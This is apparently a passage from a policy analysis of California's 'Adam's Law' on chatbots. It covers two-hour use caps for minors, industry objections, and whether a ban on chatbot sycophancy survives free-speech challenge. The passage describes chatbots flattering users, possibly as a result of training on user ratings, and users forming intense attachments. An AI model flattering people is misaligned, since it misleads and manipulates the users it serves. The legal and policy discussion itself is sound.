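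The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a practice interview is not a core social relationship, but that people do form intense attachments to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The protests over GPT-4o a month later supported the point about attachment. The hotel could still have reason for legal concern, because the customer service exception applies only to bots with no other use.

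TechNet's complaint about time limits is stronger. It argued that a two-hour cap makes little sense for a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for school. Parents can raise the limit only if they link an account to their child's, so a student whose parents never do this must stop after two hours.

### Free speech

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that a vague ban on sycophancy would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The committee's staff replied that an AI system has no speech rights of its own. They cited a US Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices in place of people. In a lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide, a judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and let the case proceed, but the parties then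 settled, so no higher court ruled on the point.

The staff's reply leaves out part of the problem that their own sources recognise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that restrictions on AI speech can still violate people's rights. Eugene Volokh and colleagues add that people can express their own views through a model by carefully shaping its output. Users may also have a right to read what a chatbot writes.

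A company that used the conduit argument to defend its chatbot's flattery would have to say that it deliberately shaped the praise as its own expression. That admission could help a prosecutor seeking the higher penalty for an intentional violation. If the company said instead that the flattery emerged from training on users' ratings, it would weaken its claim to be speaking through the chatbot.

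Rules on what a chatbot may write are probably more open to a free-speech challenge than rules on notifications. If courts struck down the ban on flattery in Adam's Law, the rest of the law could survive because the legislature made its provisions severable. California would then still regulate how long children use chatbots and when an app can contact them.
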